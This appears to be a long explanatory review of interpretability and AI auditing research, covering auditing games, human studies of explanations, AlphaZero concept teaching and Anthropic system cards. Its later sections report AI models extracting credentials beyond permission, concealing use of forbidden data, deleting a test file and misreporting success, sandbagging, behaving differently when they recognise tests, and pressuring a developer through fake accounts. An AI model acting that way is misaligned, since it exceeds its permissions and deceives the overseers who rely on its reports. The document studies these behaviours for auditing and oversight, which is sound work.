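| Auditor writes the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
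| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools only sample text from the model. Tools that use activations helped with some models and not others. Sheshadri and colleagues taught half the models their behaviour through documents describing it and half through example conversations, and trained some more thoroughly than others not to confess. On the easiest group, which learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Someone who tested only the easiest group would have recommended tools that reduce the success rate on harder models.

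Shenoy and colleagues later reported a success rate of 59% for their adapter and 53% for the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for their own best tool, so the adapter's lead may be much smaller than 6 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without the helper, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted the agent. For example, models with activations shifted towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated.

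The agent also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, a useful clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. With a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, features about AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and it identified the behaviour in 8 runs with the autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 without it. It succeeded 15 times with each of two of the helper-model tools.

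This gap makes it harder to judge the explanation methods. A poor result may mean that the tool found nothing, or that this agent, a fairly small model, couldn't use what the tool found.

### Secrets and hidden rules

Simpler experiments remove most of the investigator's work. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed instructions written in code, and one assumed the user was a particular gender. A small language model then had to guess the secret from a single exchange and the output of one tool.

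When ordinary questions led the models to use their secrets, tokens or features read from the activations raised the guesser's success rate in most settings. Reading the same things from the original model generally didn't help, so the information came from the secret and not just from the prompt. When the auditor asked for the secret outright, methods that only sample text did better. Starting the model's answer for it, or having it write the user's next message, revealed the coded instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time, though neither worked well for the secret word. Reading activations helped less here because a model can refuse a question without using the secret, so the activations may contain little information about it.

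Sampling text works well when the text is true. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested what happens when it isn't. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false rule based on other facts. An auditor saw ten decisions, with or without a tool's output, and predicted the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

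| Information in addition to the ten decisions | Model gives no explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's continuation after "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a related attribution method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
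| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. The model's own explanation was the best source when it was true and slightly worse than nothing when it was false, but an auditor of a real model wouldn't know whether it was true. The two attribution methods helped a little in all three cases, and the other tools made no reliable difference.

To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that the methods gave to each fact in the car decisions. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but about 2% with the logit lens. Which fact was being scored, such as colour or brand, accounted for 47% of the variation with the logit lens. The logit lens mostly showed what was in the prompt, which the auditor could already see.

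### Planted and naturally occurring behaviour

All these results concern behaviour that somebody planted, usually by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Such training can leave obvious traces. Cywiński and colleagues note that in an earlier draft of their paper, the secret-word model's training data contained no unrelated conversations, which biased its activations towards the secret and made the tools that read them look unrealistically effective.

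Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the method used to train a habit into a model affects whether an audit finds it. They planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military, in many small models, and matched the models for how often they showed the habit. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the habit 41.1% of the time in one large group of models, and 16.3% of the time in another group that had been trained differently to have the same habits. The ranking of training methods by how easily investigators could identify the habit also varied between habits. Investigators generally did best when they compared a model's activations with those of the model it was made from, but many real systems have no suitable model for comparison.

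Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that training had damaged their general abilities, including their ability to hold a conversation. When they retrained the models on the same rules with less damage, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Its poor result in the table may therefore be partly due to the damage. Since planting could make a success rate either too high or too low, the rate can't be corrected simply by lowering it.

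Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoided the problem by studying odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that returns random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". From many such experiments, they built a test in which an agent reads a conversation and predicts whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour.

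Activation oracles, verbalizers and sparse autoencoders had all helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved these predictions. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted secret shows up in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, such as a word nobody has mentioned. But the cause of the misread function was already in the prompt, so a tool that reports "max" and "min" adds nothing unless it also shows that the names caused the error. For edits that did change the behaviour, the verbalizer's descriptions included such a cause only 0.6% of the time.

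The test excluded interventions on activations because these could come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. Its results are therefore not evidence against methods that rely on such interventions. The researchers also revisited four cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with a verbalizer, including the English prompts that received Russian replies. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Such guesses still need checking, but they make the verbalizer less impressive as a source of ideas.

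### False alarms and further aims

In most auditing games, the investigator knows there is something to find, and many games allow several guesses. AuditBench, for instance, counts one right guess and nine wrong ones as a success. The auditor of a real model also has to be able to conclude that nothing is wrong. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. That is encouraging, but five models are too few to estimate a rate of false alarms, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

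In a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute, ten detection methods failed to reliably identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter made those models report this behaviour in 33.0% of responses. But it also produced the same report in 15.8% of responses from comparable models with other planted behaviours, so a single report would be weak evidence.

An auditor who finds the planted behaviour may still miss others. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults that Llama already had, so their agent could report a real problem and still fail the test. The adapter revealed 16 biases in the model from Marks and colleagues' game, and researchers know this was out of 52 only because they wrote the list. Šekrst and Geld point out that a production model comes with no such list, so an auditor who finds one hidden aim in it can't tell how many remain.

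## Experiments on what people learn from explanations

The agents in AuditBench sometimes had good evidence about a model and failed to use it. People can also fail to use an explanation, even a true one. Suppose a bank gives its clerks an explanation of its loan model. The explanation might help them predict which applicants the model will refuse, notice the model's mistakes, or make better lending decisions. It might also do none of these and still make them feel they understand the model. Researchers have to measure these four outcomes separately, because an explanation can improve one and leave another unchanged or make it worse.

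### A clear model of apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the common belief that people work better with a model they can read. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, nearly all of them with help from a model. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw essentially the same predictions. The researchers varied whether the model had two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and whether people could see its formula. In the formula, each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot added $1,000.

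In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who could see the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best. They were also slightly more confident in the model (by 0.25 points on a five-point scale) than people with the hidden eight-input model, but they followed its predictions no more closely. People with any of the models estimated ordinary prices better than people without one, though on average they would have done even better by copying the model.

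The researchers showed people two unusual apartments last, to see whether they would notice a large error. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, because the model didn't adjust the value of a bathroom for the number of bedrooms. People who could see a formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth.

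Readable models can still help people find errors. The researchers used the formula to design the odd apartments, since anyone who studies it can see that it will overvalue extra bathrooms. The participants had the same formula, but they were busy estimating prices and had no particular reason to look for its weak points.

### Data scientists and scrambled charts

The apartment experiments tested members of the public, and specialists might do better. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that used American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used an additive model with a graph for each input, like the later pneumonia model, and five used SHAP charts of a model made of many decision trees.

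The researchers had built common problems into the task. For example, they changed the recorded age of some high earners to 38, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values with the average. The charts then showed a sudden jump in predicted income at 38. Only 4 of the 11 data scientists expressed doubt about it. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

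Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists to test how far people would trust a chart that made no sense. For 97 participants, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared as the most important. These participants had less confidence that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention to the charts. But few voiced suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. One participant with a scrambled chart listed details such as education and marriage as signs of a high income and concluded that this "makes actual sense".

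About two thirds of all survey participants thought the model was ready for use. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in the chart for a single decision meant, and 54.6% didn't understand them at all. Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. More experienced participants read the charts better and were less willing to use the model.

The additive model's graphs were easier to read than the SHAP charts. People who used the graphs answered more questions correctly and were more sceptical of the model when the explanations were nonsense. This supports building readable models, but the jump at age 38 was just as visible in the additive model's graphs, and the participant who said the jump made sense was using those graphs.

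### Decisions by people and AI together

People are usually given explanations to help them make better decisions. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a gap of 5 points gives a g of 0.5.

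People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

What mattered much more was who was better to begin with. Two tasks from one of the experiments, which used the same procedure and equally accurate AI systems, show the pattern:

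| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Both tasks left room for improvement. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have judged 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds correctly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well can tell when to overrule the AI, while those who know it less well overrule it at the wrong times. If so, an explanation would have to supply some of the knowledge that poor judges of hotel reviews lack, and a list of the words that influenced the AI may not do that.

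Vaccaro and colleagues' recommendation that researchers pay less attention to explanations seems too strong to draw from an average. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the pooled figure mixes good explanations with bad ones. The researchers suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. The experiments also date from January 2020 to June 2023, so we can infer little from the average about people who discuss a decision with a current language model. The average is still good evidence that simply adding an explanation does not reliably improve decisions.

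### Why a persuasive explanation can increase trust in wrong answers

An explanation improves someone's judgement if it makes them more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a model is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a clerk who sees only its answers accepts 60% of them, whether they are right or wrong. The table compares two explanations that both make the clerk trust the model more:

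| What the clerk sees | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Explanation that makes every answer more convincing | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Explanation that exposes many of the errors | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 |

If a survey measured only trust, the explanation that makes every answer more convincing would score higher, because with it the clerk accepts 90 answers instead of 78. But the clerk would also accept three times as many wrong answers.

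Many explanations are of this kind because the method that produces them works equally well on right and wrong answers. SHAP divides up the score for a mistaken refusal just as it does for a correct one. A language model can also write fluent reasons for an answer it reached in another way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described doing a sum by carrying a 1. Readers who look for familiar reasons will find that account convincing, and they couldn't tell from it if the sum were wrong.

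The explanation in the apartment experiments was true, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two other reasons for people's mistakes. People who could see the formula had more numbers to read and may have overlooked the odd combination of rooms. They could also work out the model's inflated prediction in advance, which may have raised their own estimates. People without the formula tended to assume that the model would allow for the extra bathrooms, so they started from a lower figure.

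The last experiment didn't ask people to guess the model's prediction. People with the formula still corrected the model's errors less, so guessing can't be the whole cause. The researchers then showed some people a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people moved further from the model's prediction, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. A bank could do something similar by training a second model to flag unusual applications. This would help people correct errors on those applications, but not on ordinary ones.

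Another possible remedy is to have people make their own estimate first. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and those who later saw a formula corrected the errors as well as the others did. The evidence for this design is weaker, because the experiment differed from the earlier ones in other ways. The design may also work less well over time. In a pilot version, people saw the model after each estimate, and those with the two-input formula soon began to give estimates close to its predictions before seeing them. They had learned the formula, so their first estimates were no longer an independent check.

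Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the formula until someone asks for it, but did not test this. Vaccaro and colleagues propose giving the AI only the parts of a task it does better than people. Only three of their 106 experiments divided the work in advance, and the average gain in those three was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

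In all these experiments, the explanation was meant to help people use a model. An explanation can also teach people something the model has learned, so that they do the task better without it. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is a good subject for this because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes to detect many familiar chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

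AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the sequence of moves that the search rated best with sequences it rated lower. They looked for a direction in the network's activations along which each position in the best sequence scored at least as high as its counterpart in the others. Suppose the best sequence produces the activations (2, 5, 1) and (3, 4, 1), and a worse one produces (1, 5, 2) and (1, 4, 2). The direction (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 2 and 3 for the best sequence and 1 and 1 for the other. The researchers preferred directions with few nonzero numbers, like this one, because they wanted each to stand for a single idea. They also looked for directions along which the best sequence scored lower, since a good plan may work by avoiding something.

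To find difficult ideas, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then put each candidate through two filters:

- **Can it be taught?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
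- **Is it new?** They checked whether they could rebuild the direction more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's own games than from activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

The second filter measures novelty only roughly. A pattern that passes it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it could still be a new combination of ideas that players know separately.

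The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom the researchers thank in the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues). Each player studied three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried four new puzzles. The researchers never named or described the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

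| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together they solved 13 puzzles before the teaching and 24 afterwards. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, White can move a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moves it to a different square, where Black can chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreats it to the good square. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas without the pawn's advance the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly, and called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the solution. This player solved none of the four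 puzzles for that concept before the teaching and two of the four new ones afterwards.

### What the grandmasters understood

The improvement might have causes other than learning the concepts. The later puzzles may have been easier, since each concept had only four puzzles before the teaching and four after. The players may also have just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with grandmasters, who look for such moves anyway, but they could not rule it out. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained a copy on unrelated positions, and that copy improved much less. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters. A group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have shown how much of the improvement came from the concepts themselves. The researchers call their study a proof of concept and say a larger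 one is needed.

A correct move does not prove that the player understood the plan. According to the preprint, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before any teaching but missed an important follow-up, then failed on a new puzzle for the same concept. The scores can also be too harsh, because after the teaching, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another one, which counted as a mistake.

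The physicist Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen fears that scientists will soon face the same difficulty without puzzles to help them. He expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

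The AlphaZero study gives some reason for hope, since people did seem to learn from a system that plays better than they do. But chess players can succeed by finding a good move even if they can't say why it is good. Physicists also have to explain their methods to one another, and science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Krenn hopes other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, will break solutions into chunks that people can manage. Physicists would still have to understand how the chunks fit together, and the same problem remains unsolved when people try to explain a language model from its labelled neurons.

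### How short an explanation can be

Leaving details out often improves an explanation. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw the full eight-input formula were the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices. Kaur and colleagues cite work by Lage and colleagues that found longer explanations overloaded readers.

What an explanation can safely leave out depends on what the reader has to do with it. "Bathrooms and floor area raise the price" is true of the two-input model, but nobody could use it to predict a price. The full formula is enough to predict a price, but it does little to warn a busy reader about the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Adding "The model doesn't account for whether the number of bathrooms suits the number of bedrooms" would be more useful to that reader. The experiments didn't test this sentence, though the warning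 about unusual apartments had much the same purpose.

A writer can therefore shorten a true explanation until the next cut would change what readers predict or decide in the cases they will meet. The explanation's limits are usually the last thing to cut, because readers who don't know them will apply it to cases it doesn't cover. Finding the right length requires an experiment in which people use the short version on ordinary cases, unusual cases and cases the model gets wrong. Asking people whether they understand is not enough, since the data scientists overrated their own understanding.

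Some things may be too complicated for any short description we now have. Schut and colleagues summarise one of AlphaZero's concepts as, roughly, manoeuvring pieces dynamically across the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify. The label is true, but it also fits many other plans, so a player who had only the label would have little idea which move to make.

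## Explanation in deployed systems, from safety reports to the courts

Once a model is in use, the company that built it gets the fullest explanations of it. Outside auditors usually see less, and a rejected loan applicant may get a few lines in a letter.

### Inside Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to use in securing their software. Developers often release a new model with a system card, a report on its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes a long study of the model's internals. The researchers used probes, sparse autoencoder features, and an activation verbalizer, which turns activations into sentences. They mostly studied early versions of the model, which behaved worse than the final version.

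In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. When the model answered that it had no signing credentials, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for credentials and tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for security risks was active during the search, and a feature for unsafe code peaked when the model suggested tools for copying memory. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its actions as risky, but found no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong.

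The features' labels also don't show what the features do. When the researchers strengthened the unsafe-code feature, the model searched for credentials less because it more often refused to continue. When they weakened the feature, the model also searched less, but because it worked on the task by ordinary means without considering the search. In some other settings, a moderate increase in such a feature made bad behaviour more common, while a large increase made it rarer. Anthropic's explanation is that these features represent both a risky action and disapproval of it.

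Another experiment concerned destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut off real sessions just before such an action and had the model continue from there many times. Adding a direction for "peaceful" or "relaxed" to the model's activations made destructive actions more common. Directions for frustration and paranoia made them less common, apparently because the model deliberated more before acting. These interventions are good evidence about what influences the behaviour, but the researchers had trouble finding an internal explanation of how training had changed it. A simple text search of the training data sometimes worked better, and it found examples that had rewarded very similar actions.

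The card also describes a model that was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the answer, hid where it came from, and gave a wider margin of error than it needed, reasoning in writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

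No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Their inactivity is informative because the autoencoder did have features for cheating, which became active once the answer appeared. After that, features for avoiding suspicion were active, and the verbalizer produced phrases such as "maintaining plausible deniability". But the best evidence of a cover-up is the model's written reasoning, which anyone with the transcript could read. Anthropic describes no intervention in this case, so we don't know whether the features for avoiding suspicion led the model to widen the margin.

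The tools gave different results for another session, in which the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify any, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at about a tenth of the tokens, but no autoencoder feature referred to one. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned such a feature. That may be right, but verbalizers also produce false details, and Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of a grader affected the model's behavior.

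### Tests that the model may have recognised

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. To look for this, Anthropic's researchers removed test scenarios that openly mentioned testing and applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's responses. The summary of the card gives a figure of about 29% of transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The result depends heavily on what one counts:

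| What the researchers counted | Share with signs that the model recognised a test |
|---|---|
| Single responses in tests | 7.6%, with another 9.4% unclear |
| Separate conversations in tests | 28.7% |
| Whole investigations, often with several conversations | More than half |
| Single responses in ordinary coding sessions | About 0.3% |

The figure for whole investigations may be too high, because some ended with a more open conversation about the test. The researchers also built a probe by comparing prompts that described a situation as a test with prompts that described the same situation without that label. The probe's scores were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results, so at least one of the methods must be a poor measure of test awareness, and possibly both are.

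In one test, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a user asked it to arrange the purchase of highly enriched uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer described the exchange as a safety evaluation. The refusal was right either way, but an auditor would want to know whether the model would also have refused if it had treated the request as real.

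The researchers therefore tried to suppress this awareness. They found three directions in the model's activations, for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed, and pushed the activations the opposite way. They limited the push to about a tenth of the size of a typical activation, because stronger pushes began to produce garbled text. As a control, they pushed along directions with no relevant meaning, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

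Suppressing test awareness made misbehaviour moderately more common. Helping people with harmful requests increased most, while deception barely changed. Even so, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without any suppression, so test awareness probably doesn't explain most of its good behaviour. But the suppression was weak and may have left much of the awareness in place. The directions may also affect caution in general, so some of the increase may have had nothing to do with recognising tests. The experiment also used an early version of the model, and the final one might respond differently.

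### The newest models

Anthropic has since found similar signs in more capable models. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internals showed awareness that these actions broke the rules.

The newest models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. The new system card, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), reports test awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge counts it if the internal evidence links awareness of a test to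 a particular choice the model made. This definition is stricter than the one behind the 29% for Mythos Preview, so the two figures aren't comparable.

cheema objects that the new card contains little or nothing on how test awareness changes the model's behaviour. If 43% of transcripts involve a choice that the awareness shaped, readers need to know whether the model became more careful or less so, and by how much.

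*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that required no access to model internals. Models were given a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, which Fable 5.2 took in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but it suggests that Fable 5.2's good test results may partly reflect an ability to recognise tests.

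Real incidents have made it more urgent to explain how models behave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested.

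Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, set the company the goal of making interpretability able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also predicted a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Such a scan could reveal tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses in safeguards, among other things. He worried that AI might become extremely powerful before it existed.

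Inspection has become more useful since then. The essay's main example of finding faults was an exercise in which the fault had been planted. By 2026, Anthropic was looking for real faults while it trained Mythos Preview. A program flagged transcripts in which features for chosen concepts, such as deception or distress, were more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Another program removed uninteresting cases, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception, and people examined the most worrying of the rest. In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for it, so it emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt was active. A bug in the training task had left the model without the tool, and might have taught it to ignore restrictions.

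But this is far from reliable detection of most problems. Before most staff could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested an early version for 24 hours, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested for part of the review. It found no sign of coherent harmful goals and approved internal use. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff used the model for long tasks. In the credentials and database cases, the researchers knew from the transcripts what the model had done and used the internal tools to help interpret it. To show that it had met Amodei's goal, Anthropic would need a record of the problems its tools had found before the model's behaviour revealed them, and of the problems the tools had missed.

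Amodei thought it too early for governments to require such scans and proposed that companies disclose how they test their models. The system cards do this in unusual detail, but the company chooses what to test and what to publish.

### What outside auditors can see

How much an outsider can check depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds:

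| Access | What the auditor can use | A question it could help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Does the model behave differently if told that it is in a test? |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | How close was the model to giving another answer? |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to retrain | Does weakening a feature change the model's actions? |
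| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Which training examples encouraged a habit? |

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who sees only a model's outputs can prove that a fault exists, by finding an input that triggers it, but can't prove that one is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of innocent-looking answers. The usual limits of probes apply, so the auditor would have to try more than one type of classifier, and a successful prediction wouldn't show that the model used the information.

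*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on outputs and treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that running a system shows how that system behaves, whatever is inside it. The two positions are compatible, and trial audits of models with planted behaviour support parts of both. In AuditBench, the most successful tools only sampled text, while the teams that looked for a hidden aim in a Claude model depended on its training data. Some auditors may therefore find a searchable copy of the training data more useful than access to the model's internals.

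Developers often refuse such access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk. An auditor could send analyses to the developer's computers and receive the results without being able to copy the weights. The developer could also provide a mock model and mock data, which the auditor would use to prepare tests for the developer to run on the real model and data. Or auditors could work at the developer's offices, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites.

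Current arrangements can be much narrower. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they relied only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have removed passages or blocked publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A review like this can test the company's argument but not the measurements behind it. The reviewers expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is also based on documents, and assesses how transparent and checkable the card is without testing the models.

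Even preparing records for an outsider can uncover incidents that a company's own search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. While gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

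The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, should lead to more outside audits. How much they reveal will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine. Auditors can establish whether a company follows its own safety procedures by examining its internal controls. To check an explanation of a model's behaviour, they would also need to run the model and, for claims about features, intervene on it.

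### A dispute over credit limits

In banking, people have long asked why an automated system treated them as it did. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, used an algorithm to set the limits, and many people suspected the algorithm of discriminating against women.

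The New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in 2021. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. For the individual complaints the department reviewed, the bank could identify the factors behind its decisions, such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments.

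The investigators needed the results for many applicants to find out whether the bank treated women worse, since explaining one couple's limits could not show a pattern. They needed the factors in an individual decision to find out why that person got a low limit. The bank had explanations of individual decisions all along, but its customers had struggled to get them.

### What a refused applicant can demand

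In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give people the specific reasons for refusing them credit, or to tell them how to request those reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons must be the main ones and accurately describe factors the lender considered. Saying that an applicant's score was too low isn't enough. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter can just say "length of credit history".

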